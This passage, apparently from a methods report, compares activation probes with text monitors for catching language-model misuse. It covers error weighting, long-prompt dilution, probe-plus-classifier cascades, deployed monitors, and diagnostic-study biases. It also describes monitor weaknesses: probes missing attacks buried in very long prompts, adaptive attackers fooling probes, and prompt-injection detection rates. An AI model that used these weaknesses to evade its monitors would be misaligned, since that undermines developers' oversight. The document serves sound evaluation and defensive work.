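The stronger wording may date from an earlier version of the metric, which gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight after finding that it led to extremely high miss rates, and they publish both sets of results. With the earlier weights, the selected probe has a test error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the earlier weights make a miss as bad as about 200 false flags. Which monitor is better therefore depends on the weight, as it did for the invented Monitors A and C.

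The reversal also happened partly because the researchers could raise the probe's threshold to suit the new weights. The prompted models could output only yes or no, so their error rates stayed the same. A text monitor with an adjustable score might have kept its lead.

It is hard to say how certain the gap between 2.04% and 2.64% is, because the error bars for the probe and Flash measure different things. For each probe design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. The probe's error bars show how much the result would vary if they repeated this process. Flash's error bars show the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. The overlap between the two sets of bars is therefore not a test of the difference.

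The result depends heavily on a few prompts. Half the weight for ordinary traffic falls on 812 long prompts. Flash wrongly flagged 6 of them, and the selected probe wrongly flagged 10. The probe's four extra false flags account for more than a third of the gap in test error.

### Long prompts

The probes did worst on inputs much longer than their training examples. The main training set contained only short prompts. The long test prompts were built around large amounts of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The mean linear probe missed 99% of the long-context attacks. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a prompt that long, so it hardly changes the average over all tokens.

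Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false positives more likely as prompts get longer. If each token in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would be flagged 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. One probe that relied on the highest token scores caught every long-context attack but also flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts.

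The running average that worked for Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not solve the problem at these lengths. It missed only 1.7% of the long-context attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long ordinary prompts. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest of these averages as its score. It missed more of the long-context attacks (3.0%) but flagged only 1.2% of the long ordinary prompts.

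Training on long prompts gave the lowest test error of any probe but cost 22 times as much. Better-designed probes trained on short prompts had nearly the same error.

The simple linear probes in this study were probably weaker than they needed to be. In a separate test on 12 public datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier research reached 0.944. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. Poor settings cannot fully explain the long-context failure, though, because the attention probe did well on short prompts and still missed 88% of the long-context attacks. Flash Lite, a text monitor, missed 55% of them.

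This gives developers a reason to be careful with results on short text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues truncated their recorded attacks at 20,000 tokens, so their low attack success rates provide little evidence about inputs 45 times as long.

### Sending the uncertain cases to Flash

At a prevalence of 0.01%, Flash would make about ten more net catches per million exchanges than the selected probe, based on the average rates in the table. This counts a miss as equal to 1,000 false flags and ignores hard negatives. If checking an exchange with Flash cost one cent, the same as answering it in the earlier example, each extra net catch would cost about $1,000. If each false flag cost $1, a net catch would also be worth $1,000, so the two monitors would be about equally good value under these assumptions.

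A cascade can do better than either alone. Kramár and colleagues let the probe clear exchanges with low scores and flag those with high scores, and sent the rest to Flash. One cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when about 8% of cases went to Flash, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse.

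This comparison directly tests what a probe adds, because the baseline is Flash and the combined system is Flash plus a probe. Results on the individual datasets suggest that the combination might help because the two monitors tended to miss different kinds of attacks. The selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and Flash missed 8.7%, but on newly generated jailbreaks the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

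The gain is still uncertain. The error bars overlap for most settings of the cascade, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about how the methods rank. They also plotted the results by varying the thresholds on the test data, which they consider harmless because only one quantity varies. However, picking the lowest point on such a curve makes the cascade look somewhat better than it would on new data.

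Even if the cascade were only as accurate as Flash, it would save a developer about 98% of the cost of monitoring. As with Anthropic's production system, the argument for the probe is that it saves money without an obvious loss of detection.

Kramár and colleagues say that neither their probes nor their cascade significantly reduces the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. They monitored only inputs and did not test probes that read every layer, the design that worked best at Anthropic.

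### Monitors in service in late 2026

Google has used the findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. Anthropic has kept the two-stage design. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and sends anything it flags as cybersecurity-related to a separately trained language model. Whether the conversation is blocked depends on both verdicts.

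This probe checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, whereas the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* checked for signs of harm. The subject should be easier to recognise than bad intent, and an attacker would have to hide the subject to get past the probe. But the text classifier has to process every harmless conversation about security, so the saving depends on how common these are.

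Anthropic reports that the safeguards flagged essentially every harmful example in its test of cyber coverage. That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the probe and the classifier each contributed. If a baseline already catches every harmful example in a test, the test can't show any improvement in detection over that baseline.

Anthropic accepts more false flags on Fable 5.1 than it did on some other models. It says that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5 because the newer model is more capable and the company wanted a wider margin of safety. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead of the user getting a refusal. A false flag therefore disrupts the user less, which justifies a lower threshold for flagging.

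Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying that more than 95% of sessions with the earlier Fable 5 involved no such switch, which means fewer than 5% had at least one. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5 has safeguards for several subjects.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and refined it afterwards, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release. For a developer in that position, a better monitor may be worth more than its effect on flagged traffic suggests, because it can make a model safe enough to release sooner.

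Other companies are also building probes. Alfano and colleagues cite reports from October and November 2026 by OpenAI and by the research company Goodfire, whose report covers monitors for Kimi K3. Their own probe, for Reflection AI's Beam model, reads one layer and has a small memory that it updates at every token. They trained it on about a million labelled chunks of agent sessions, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation. They compared it with text monitors including Kimi K3, which they prompted but did not train. The table shows results at thresholds meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions.

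| Test | Harmful cases caught: probe | Harmful cases caught: Kimi K3 | Harmless cases flagged: probe | Harmless cases flagged: Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Whole agent sessions | 94.1% | 92.6% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated requests | 78.7% | 75.5% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | – | – | 0.56% | 0.03% |

Alfano and colleagues lead with the probe's 20-point advantage on chunks. Part of that advantage comes from a looser setting, since the probe also flagged more harmless chunks, but it remained ahead when the monitors were compared over the same range of false-positive rates. On whole sessions, the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points. Which result matters depends on what the developer does with a flag. Stopping a response at the harmful step requires a monitor that finds the right chunk. If the developer only wants to suspend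 an account, it is enough to detect harm somewhere in the session, and the two monitors are nearly equal at that.

At a stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe's lead on whole sessions was larger. It caught 80% of harmful sessions, and the best text monitor, GLM-5.3 Flash, caught 73%. On isolated requests, however, all three text monitors did better than the probe over the range of false positive rates below 10%. The text monitors also flagged fewer ordinary coding sessions, though they judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise a false alarm at any token.

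These comparisons test a trained probe as a replacement for text monitors that were not trained for the task. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same million chunks would be a stronger baseline. As in the sabotage tests, a language model labeled the data by reading the text, so the probe's advantage is that it detects misuse with less compute, not that it adds new information.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. About 8.3% of the attempts had originally succeeded, and 0.6% both succeeded and went unflagged by the probe. The probe missed at least one successful attempt for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The attackers had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay does not show how well it would detect attacks from people who could adapt to it.

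## How study design creates or hides an increment

An increment can look larger or smaller than it is when the baseline is untrained, when a language model supplies the labels, or when attackers get no feedback, as in the study by Alfano and colleagues.

Medical researchers have studied such effects for decades. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* sorts them into five kinds, which concern how researchers select patients, whose results they verify and how they decide who is ill. According to *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, only 39% of 308 rated studies of blood clot tests had a low risk of bias in every respect.

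### Weak baselines

New markers of heart disease risk usually have to improve on the Framingham risk score, which combines age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. *Assessment of Claims of Improved Prediction Beyond the Framingham Risk Score* (Tzoulaki, Liberopoulos and Ioannidis, 2009) reviewed 79 studies that added another predictor to it. Four in five claimed better prediction, but 62% had not calculated or used the score as its developers proposed. Gains in AUC of 0.05 or more appeared only where the score's own AUC was 0.72 or less.

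That pattern doesn't prove bad practice, because a weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement even in a perfect study. Pang, Pilkington and colleagues (2018), in *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers*, come closer to isolating the effect of a distorted baseline. In studies that had heavily altered the Framingham score, its median AUC was 0.64, and adding a heart scan raised the AUC by a median of 0.07. In the other studies, the medians were 0.70 and 0.05. Altering the score can also inflate its AUC. Tzoulaki and colleagues found higher AUCs in the studies that misused the score, perhaps because some researchers had refitted its weights to their own patients.

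A text monitor's performance can depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on detecting indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in emails or other material that an agent reads. Across four prompts, the TPR ranged from 11% at an FPR of 1.4% to 93% at an FPR of 18.9%. The most sensitive prompt flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, making it unusable. At an FPR of 3.5%, the best usable prompt caught 46% of injections, while a probe on the same model caught 68%. A researcher who had tried only the least sensitive prompt would probably have reported a much larger lead for the probe.

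*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes detectors for answers that a language model would grade unfairly. The activation-based detectors were trained on labelled examples, while the text detector was GPT-4o-mini, prompted without examples. The text detector did far worse, but this could be due to its input or to its lack of training for this task. A text classifier trained on the same examples would have separated the two explanations.

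In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI tested probes on a version of GPT-4o. With enough labelled examples, the probes detected harassment, violence and factual errors better than the model did when simply asked. The researchers consider the model's scores pessimistic because they spent little effort on the prompts and did not let it reason before answering. They add that a much smaller text classifier, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

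Tillman and Mossing also tested a probe as an add-on. The probe read the activations after the model received a question about the passage, and a second classifier combined the probe's score with the model's own answer. The combination did no better than the better of the two alone. The probe and the answer came from the same computation on the same question, so their errors may have overlapped heavily.

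### Adding a method to a full set of alternatives

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, devised a test that makes a weak baseline harder to exploit. A practitioner tries a set of methods on validation data, picks the one with the highest AUC and measures it on test data. A new method is useful if adding it to the set improves the test result.

The study's new method was a probe trained on sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. The existing set of methods contained five kinds of ordinary probe, from logistic regression to small neural networks. With the new method added, the procedure selected it on 14 of 113 classification tasks with plenty of balanced data, and average performance fell slightly. A likely reason is that validation scores are noisy, so each extra option is another chance to pick the wrong method. The new probes also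 brought no average gain when training data were scarce or one class was rare.

An earlier team had reported a small advantage for such probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce one. In their main comparison, the new and ordinary probes both read only the last token of each text, and the new probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. On 60 of the datasets, the researchers then let only the new probes use every token, and the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token and the researchers used validation data to choose which version to use.

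This study compares one white-box method with another, so it doesn't measure what activations add to text. *GateWatch* (2026), which reuses 24 of the datasets, also uses the best of the five ordinary probes on each task as a baseline. Beating that baseline would still not show a gain over a text classifier. To test for that gain, the developer has to include text monitors in the quiver, including several prompts and a fine-tuned classifier, and see whether adding the probe improves the final choice. If the probe is meant to be an add-on, the quiver should also include combined monitors.

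### Shortcuts that both monitors can learn

A monitor can score well by learning something that accompanies harm in the test data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models to separate a collection of harmful prompts from a collection of ordinary instructions. On new prompts from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate.

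The probes failed badly on other collections of prompts. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set, and 5.4% of the harmless prompts in another set. Because it flagged harmless prompts at about ten times the rate of harmful ones, a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the failure.

The probes that Wang and colleagues tested had evidently learned to detect phrasing and vocabulary more than harm. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. After GPT-4o reworded a selection of them, the probes flagged 17% or less. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

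A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was more than 95% accurate on most of the original tests. The tests were therefore too easy to show whether activations added anything, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful. The models' answers were at least 96.5% accurate, even on the collections where the probes had failed. The models could therefore recognise the harm, but the probes had not learned to use that ability. However, these probes learned from a few hundred prompts, with the harmful ones drawn from a single source, so the result is weaker evidence about probes that companies train on large and varied datasets.

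Fomin measured the same problem on a larger scale, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The usual procedure splits each dataset between training and testing.

| Model | AUC, datasets split | AUC, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
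| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could predict the label by recognising the source dataset. A separate classifier could identify the source from the raw activations 89% of the time. Datasets that mixed the two classes also showed a gap, so single-class datasets explain only part of it. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

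Shortcuts can hide an increment or create one. If both monitors learn them, both get nearly everything right, and neither has much room to improve on the other. If only the probe has trained on the sources that supply the test data, its knowledge of those sources looks like an advantage of reading activations. Fomin avoided this error by scoring the probe only on datasets left out of its training when comparing it with existing text classifiers. In that comparison, which monitor did better depended on the type of attack. At similar false positive rates, Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests and the probe caught 65%. The probe caught 53% of indirect injections, compared with 27% for Llama Guard.

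An easy control is to train a very simple text classifier on the same examples as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes four such controls for probes that detect unsafe prompts. The classifiers use single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, short runs of characters, or only the prompt's length. If a probe barely beats one of them, the comparison doesn't show that the probe needs the activations.

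### Clear-cut cases

*Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to select unusually clear cases, a problem called spectrum bias. Medical studies with this design have reported odds ratios about three times as high as those in studies of ordinary patients. Test sets for monitors often have the same design, with harmful prompts from red-teamers and harmless ones from another source.

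Researchers can make the cases clearer by discarding doubtful ones, as McKenzie and colleagues did when they filtered the labels in their high-stakes data. Tillman and Mossing had GPT-4o answer each question in their test of factual errors five times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The probes beat the prompted model by a wide margin on this task. But because all five answers to a question had the same label, a probe could succeed by recognising the kind of question GPT-4o gets wrong, without judging the answer.

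Discarding borderline cases raises the AUC, but it can raise or lower the increment. Suppose half of the harmful exchanges and half of the harmless ones are borderline. Within each group, a text classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their average is 1.5 for clearly harmful exchanges, 0.25 for borderline harmful ones, −0.25 for borderline harmless ones and −1.5 for clearly harmless ones. A probe whose errors are independent of the classifier's separates harmful from harmless exchanges by one standard deviation in both clear and borderline cases. The combined monitor adds half the probe's score to the classifier's.

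| Test set | Text classifier | Combined monitor | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 0.851 | 0.892 | 0.041 |
| Clear exchanges only | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.004 |

Here the filter hides about nine-tenths of the increment, because the probe helps most where the text classifier is unsure. The filter would also make a probe that only recognises dangerous subjects look better than it is. Such a probe separates bomb-making from baking but wrongly flags the question about the Python process, and a test set without questions like that would not reveal this weakness.

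Balancing the two classes changes the AUC only if the researcher does it by choosing particular cases, for example by keeping only harmless exchanges that look nothing like attacks.

### Labels from a text reader

A test looks better than it is when its own result helps decide who counts as ill. Kohn and colleagues call this incorporation bias. The same bias can favor the existing test against which a new one is compared. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the definition of infection included the comparison test, such as C-reactive protein.

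Monitor studies often get their labels from a language model that reads only the text. Suppose 100 exchanges are harmful, but the labelling model marks 20 of them as harmless because their harm shows only in the activations. The baseline monitor catches 60 of the visible cases. The combined monitor catches the same 60 and 12 of the hidden ones, but the study counts those 12 as false positives.

| | True labels | Labels from a text reader |
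|---|---|---|
| Exchanges counted as harmful | 100 | 80 |
| TPR of the baseline monitor | 60% | 75% |
| TPR of the combined monitor | 72% | 75% |
| Correct flags counted as false | 0 | 12 |

With the text reader's labels, the increment disappears and the combined monitor appears to raise 12 extra false alarms. The source of the labels matters little for ordinary misuse but a lot for deception and hidden goals. Labels for those cases should come from how the researchers built them, as with the hidden-goal models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested.

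Ordinary labelling errors can also penalise the better monitor. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one sparse autoencoder feature often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a widely used collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, the feature agreed with the majority much more often than an ordinary probe did, but each of these agreements counted as an error under the original labels. The language models are an imperfect standard too, since human judges in an earlier study disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

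When no trustworthy labels exist, statisticians can treat the truth as unknown and estimate it from how often two tests agree. Ling and colleagues explain that two yes-or-no tests produce four combinations of results, which supply only three independent frequencies. The model has five unknowns (the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity), so the researcher needs outside knowledge of at least two. If the tests tend to make the same errors, there are seven unknowns and the researcher needs outside knowledge of four. The method suits a common disease better than rare misuse, because at a prevalence of 0.01%, an error of 0.01 percentage points in an assumed FPR miscounts as many exchanges as there are harmful ones.

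### Exchanges that nobody reviews

Doctors rarely perform a biopsy on someone whose screening test was normal, so they seldom discover what the test missed. Begg and Greenes warned in 1983 that leaving out patients whose diagnosis was never verified can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy, and they proposed a correction. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer.

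Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction assumes that among patients with the same scan result, cancer is equally common in those who had biopsies and those who didn't. About 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans would then have cancer, so the sensitivity would be 67/117, or 57%.

A developer who reviews only flagged exchanges has the same problem. In the invented example, reviewers see the 70 harmful exchanges that Monitor A flags but not the 30 it misses. If the developer then uses these reviews to judge Monitor B, they will count the 4 harmful exchanges that only A catches but not the 14 that only B catches, so B will appear to catch 4 fewer than A when it actually catches 10 more.

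Reviewing every exchange that either monitor flags corrects this. It takes only 1,384 reviews and shows that B catches 80 harmful exchanges and A catches 70. The developer can then calculate the increment in net benefit at those thresholds without finding the 16 harmful exchanges that both monitors miss. But calculating the TPR and the AUC requires an estimate of the misses, and a random sample would need about a million labeled exchanges to include 100 harmful ones.

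Sampling by score needs far fewer. The developer sorts exchanges into groups by their scores, reviews a larger share of the suspicious groups, and gives each harmful exchange a weight to make up for those not reviewed:

$$\hat H = \sum_s \frac{N_s}{n_s}\,h_s$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of exchanges in group $s$, $n_s$ is the number reviewed, $h_s$ is the number found harmful, and $\hat H$ is the estimated total.

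| Group | Exchanges | Actually harmful | Reviewed | Harmful found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A or B | 1,384 | 84 | 1,384 | 84 | 1 |
| Next-highest scores | 20,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 2 | 5 |
| All others | 978,616 | 6 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 98 |

These 15,384 reviews yield about 86 harmful exchanges, while reviewing the same number of randomly chosen exchanges would yield one or two. The estimated total of harmful exchanges is usually close to 94, so Monitor B's estimated TPR is 85% instead of the true 80%.

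The weights are valid only if reviewers choose exchanges at random within each group. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that if other information influences who is verified, the predictive values are biased too. That would happen if reviewers also picked exchanges because a user had complained. The groups must also be based on both monitors' scores. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies the Begg and Greenes correction to three screening tests at once.

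Even with valid weights, the number of harmful exchanges in the lowest-scoring group remains uncertain. If the developer found one there, the estimated total would rise from 94 to 192 and Monitor B's TPR would fall to 42%. If the developer reviewed 10,000 exchanges from the group and found none harmful, the group could still plausibly contain nearly 300. Cronin and Vickers found similar instability in simulated screening studies, each with 5,000 people and a true AUC of 0.750. When 10% of the people had been verified, the middle 95% of corrected AUCs ran from 0.577 to 0.860.

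To show that the last group contains fewer than ten harmful exchanges, the developer would have to review about 290,000 exchanges from it and find no harmful ones. A language model could label that many cheaply, but it would probably miss the same harm that a text monitor misses. If experts review the flagged exchanges and a language model reviews the rest, the study also has what Kohn and colleagues call differential verification, because the weaker standard applies to the unflagged exchanges, where any misses would be.

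### Choosing the winner on the test data

A developer building a probe has to choose a layer, a pooling rule, a random seed and a threshold. If the developer uses the test data to make these choices, the chosen probe looks better than it is. Suppose 20 layers are equally good and each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.010. If the errors were independent, the highest measured AUC would overstate that layer's true AUC by 0.019 on average. Errors on a shared test set are correlated, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the overstatement to about 0.006, which is still larger than the AUC gain from adding C-reactive protein to the standard heart risk factors.

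Medical studies show signs of the same bias. Tzoulaki and colleagues found that 15 of the 79 Framingham studies modelled the new marker in several ways but reported only one. Those 15 reported larger gains in AUC than the others. In the review of newborn infections, 16 of the 18 studies chose their cut-offs after seeing the results.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues fitted the weights of their combined monitors on the test set. In the comparison of four models, Fomin selected each model's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, so the true drops in AUC may be slightly larger than those in the table. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a more complex detector scored 0.926 on development data and a simpler one scored 0.883, but most of that advantage disappeared on data from other domains.

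Separate validation data remove this bias but do not ensure that both monitors are tuned equally. Tillman and Mossing compared several layers and settings for their probes but barely adjusted the text monitor's prompt. An untuned text monitor inflates the measured increment even on clean test data, so a developer who searches 20 layers should also try a comparable range of prompts or classifiers.

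### New traffic and new models

Even a well-designed study measures the increment only for the traffic and model it tested. On different traffic, both monitors may get worse, and the increment changes if one degrades more than the other. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the text into French. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them in other languages. The probes that read activations after a question about the passage held up fairly well, while those built on sparse autoencoders did poorly. Two probes with the same increment in English could therefore have very different increments in other languages.

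A probe must be retrained for each new model, and the new probe may perform differently. Fomin trained probes by the same method on the same data for several models and tested them on attacks against agents that use software tools. In one dataset, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. These models come from different companies, so successive versions of one model would probably differ less, but a developer still can't assume that a retrained probe will keep its predecessor's increment. A text classifier needs no retraining, but its accuracy may also change if the new model's answers are harder or easier to classify.

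### Users who adapt

*Activation Monitoring*, an early workshop paper, reports that probes withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors. Later evidence is less encouraging. Fomin cites research in which attackers bypassed twelve recent defences by adapting to them, and cautions that even a test on datasets left out of training covers only a fixed set of attacks.

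An increment measured on a fixed dataset describes the gain on a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. Suppose the baseline monitor misses 30% of attempts, and a combined monitor that adds a probe misses 15%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can make 30 of them has a 99% chance of getting at least one past the combined monitor, so the increment is almost worthless. The same probe is worth much more if the developer suspends accounts after three flags, because it lowers the attacker's chance of success before suspension from 66% to 39%.

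Attackers learn from failure and share what works, so their attempts are not really independent. Once the probe is in use, the methods that spread are the ones that get past both monitors. The monitors' errors overlap completely on these methods, even if they overlapped little on recorded attacks.

An attacked probe can make the combined monitor worse than the text classifier alone. In the earlier example of two monitors with independent errors, averaging their scores raises the AUC from the classifier's 0.921 to 0.960. If attackers make harmful exchanges look harmless to the probe while the classifier still works, the AUC of the average falls to 0.841, because the probe now adds only noise. The developer could instead flag any exchange that either monitor scores highly enough. An attacker who fooled the probe would still have to get past the classifier, but the developer would have to accept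 more false flags or raise both thresholds.

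## What evidence to require before deploying a monitor

No single study can rule out a weak baseline, a shortcut in the test data and an adaptive attacker together. Medical researchers have similar doubts about every new biomarker, so they test it in stages and run the expensive tests only if it passes the cheap ones.

### How medicine stages the evidence

In 2009 the American Heart Association published criteria for new markers of cardiovascular risk, written by Hlatky and colleagues. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as a sequence. Researchers first establish proof of concept and validate the marker prospectively in independent populations. They then show that it adds information beyond what standard markers provide, assess its effects on treatment and outcomes, and determine whether it is cost-effective.

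The association's updated criteria, *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models* (Khan, Greenland and colleagues, 2026), advise comparing a new marker with the most current or widely accepted risk model. Where no such model exists, researchers should enter the established risk factors as measurements, not categories. Recording only whether someone has high blood pressure understates how much blood pressure contributes to risk. Similarly, if a developer reduces a text classifier's score to "flagged" or "not flagged" before adding a probe, the probe gets credit for information that the score already contained.

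Khan and colleagues want the change in the C-statistic reported with a confidence interval instead of a p-value. There is no agreed minimum for this change, but they offer as a benchmark the 0.09 increase (interval 0.06 to 0.13) from adding coronary artery calcium, measured by a scan, to a standard risk model. Developers can't apply that benchmark to a text classifier with an AUC of 0.98, because its AUC can rise by at most 0.02.

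*Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues, 2001) proposed five phases for developing cancer screening biomarkers. The last column of the table adds a rough counterpart for monitors.

| Phase | Cancer marker | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare tumours with healthy tissue to find leads | Look for activations that differ between harmful and harmless text |
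| 2 | Test an assay on patients with known cancer and on people without it | Test a trained probe on recorded attacks and ordinary prompts |
| 3 | Test stored samples taken before diagnosis | Test frozen monitors on stored traffic that nobody had sorted in advance |
| 4 | Screen people and investigate the positives | Run the monitor on live traffic and review its flags |
| 5 | Run a randomised trial to see whether screening reduces deaths | Assign accounts at random to see whether the monitor reduces harm |

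Most published tests of probes correspond to phase 2, in which a medical test is tried on patients who have already been diagnosed. Pepe and colleagues use prostate specific antigen to show why that is not enough. At a false positive rate of 5%, the antigen test detected roughly 80% of cancers at diagnosis, 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier. A screening programme needs to detect the early cancers, which a phase 2 study leaves out.

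The 2008 PRoBE study design (prospective specimen collection, retrospective blinded evaluation) makes the third phase more rigorous. Researchers enrol people from the population that would take the test and store their samples before anyone knows who will fall ill. Later they randomly select people who did and didn't fall ill from the same group, and the laboratory measures the marker without knowing which samples are which. A developer can similarly store traffic, have reviewers label a sample of it without seeing any monitor's score, and then run frozen monitors on that sample. Unlike a laboratory with a limited supply of blood, a developer that keeps the model's weights can recompute the activations as often as it likes.

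The PRoBE design also discourages matching non-cases to cases on factors that doctors already use, because a matched sample can't show how much a marker adds to those factors. A developer would make the same mistake by choosing harmless exchanges that the text classifier scores as highly as the harmful ones. The classifier would then look useless, and almost any working probe would seem to add a lot.

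### How few markers get through

The failure rate for the later stages is hard to estimate because most candidates never reach them. Khan and colleagues cite a review of 1,382 models for predicting cardiovascular disease, 58% of which had never been validated on outside data. Petroaie and colleagues write that most marker studies stop after testing incremental value, and few go on to a randomised trial of care guided by the marker.

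Candidates that do get further often disappoint. Tripathy and Patel describe a model for heart patients that combined two blood markers with diabetes and hypertension. Its C-index fell from 0.768 in its development data to 0.633 on external validation. In a guideline on the website of ADLM, a laboratory medicine association, an expert panel reviewed about ten kinds of marker for preventing a first heart attack or stroke. Only C-reactive protein met all the panel's criteria, and it added 0.004 to the C-index in the cohort study described earlier.

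Research on blood markers for ovarian cancer provides a well-documented failure. Researchers had described many panels of markers but had rarely tested them on blood taken before diagnosis. *A framework for evaluating biomarkers for early detection* reports a test of five panels, each with six to eight markers, on stored blood from a large American screening trial. The laboratory measured 28 markers in samples from 118 women who later developed the disease and 951 matched controls, without knowing which were which. This work led Pinsky and Zhu to ask why 27 markers had failed to improve substantially on CA-125. In a related study on blood from the same trial, all the markers did worse in samples taken more than six months before diagnosis.

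A marker can also lose its value because the baseline improves. *Biomarker Development in Cardiology* (Kott, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) reviews h-FABP, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Studies in 2004 and 2008 found that it detected more heart attacks in the first hours than the troponin tests of the time, though with more false positives. High-sensitivity troponin tests have since become standard, and recent studies found h-FABP unreliable even as part of a decision rule. Likewise, a probe's advantage over the current text classifier may disappear within a year if the classifier improves.

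Testing for some markers does improve patients' outcomes. Khan and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors screened people for B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone released by a strained heart, and gave those with high levels closer care. Fewer of the screened patients developed heart failure or weakened heart function.

### Proposed requirements for a monitor

The following requirements are a proposal that adapts the medical stages to monitors. They are not an existing standard.

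Petroaie and colleagues argue that a marker is useful only for a particular decision in a particular population. Before testing a probe, a developer should likewise write down its role, the harm it should detect, the traffic it will monitor, what happens after a flag, and the minimum acceptable performance. Two examples from the PRoBE proposal show how much this minimum can vary. For a test to decide which women with suspicious breast lesions need a biopsy, the researchers wanted a TPR of 98% and would accept an FPR of 75%, because all these women would otherwise have the biopsy. For ovarian cancer screening in the general population, they would accept an FPR of at most 2%, but a TPR of 20% a year before diagnosis might be enough.

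Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues, in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, show how to derive such targets from net benefit before a study begins. For an addition that raises both the TPR and the FPR, the net benefit formula gives the condition

$$\frac{\Delta\mathrm{TPR}}{\Delta\mathrm{FPR}} > w\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

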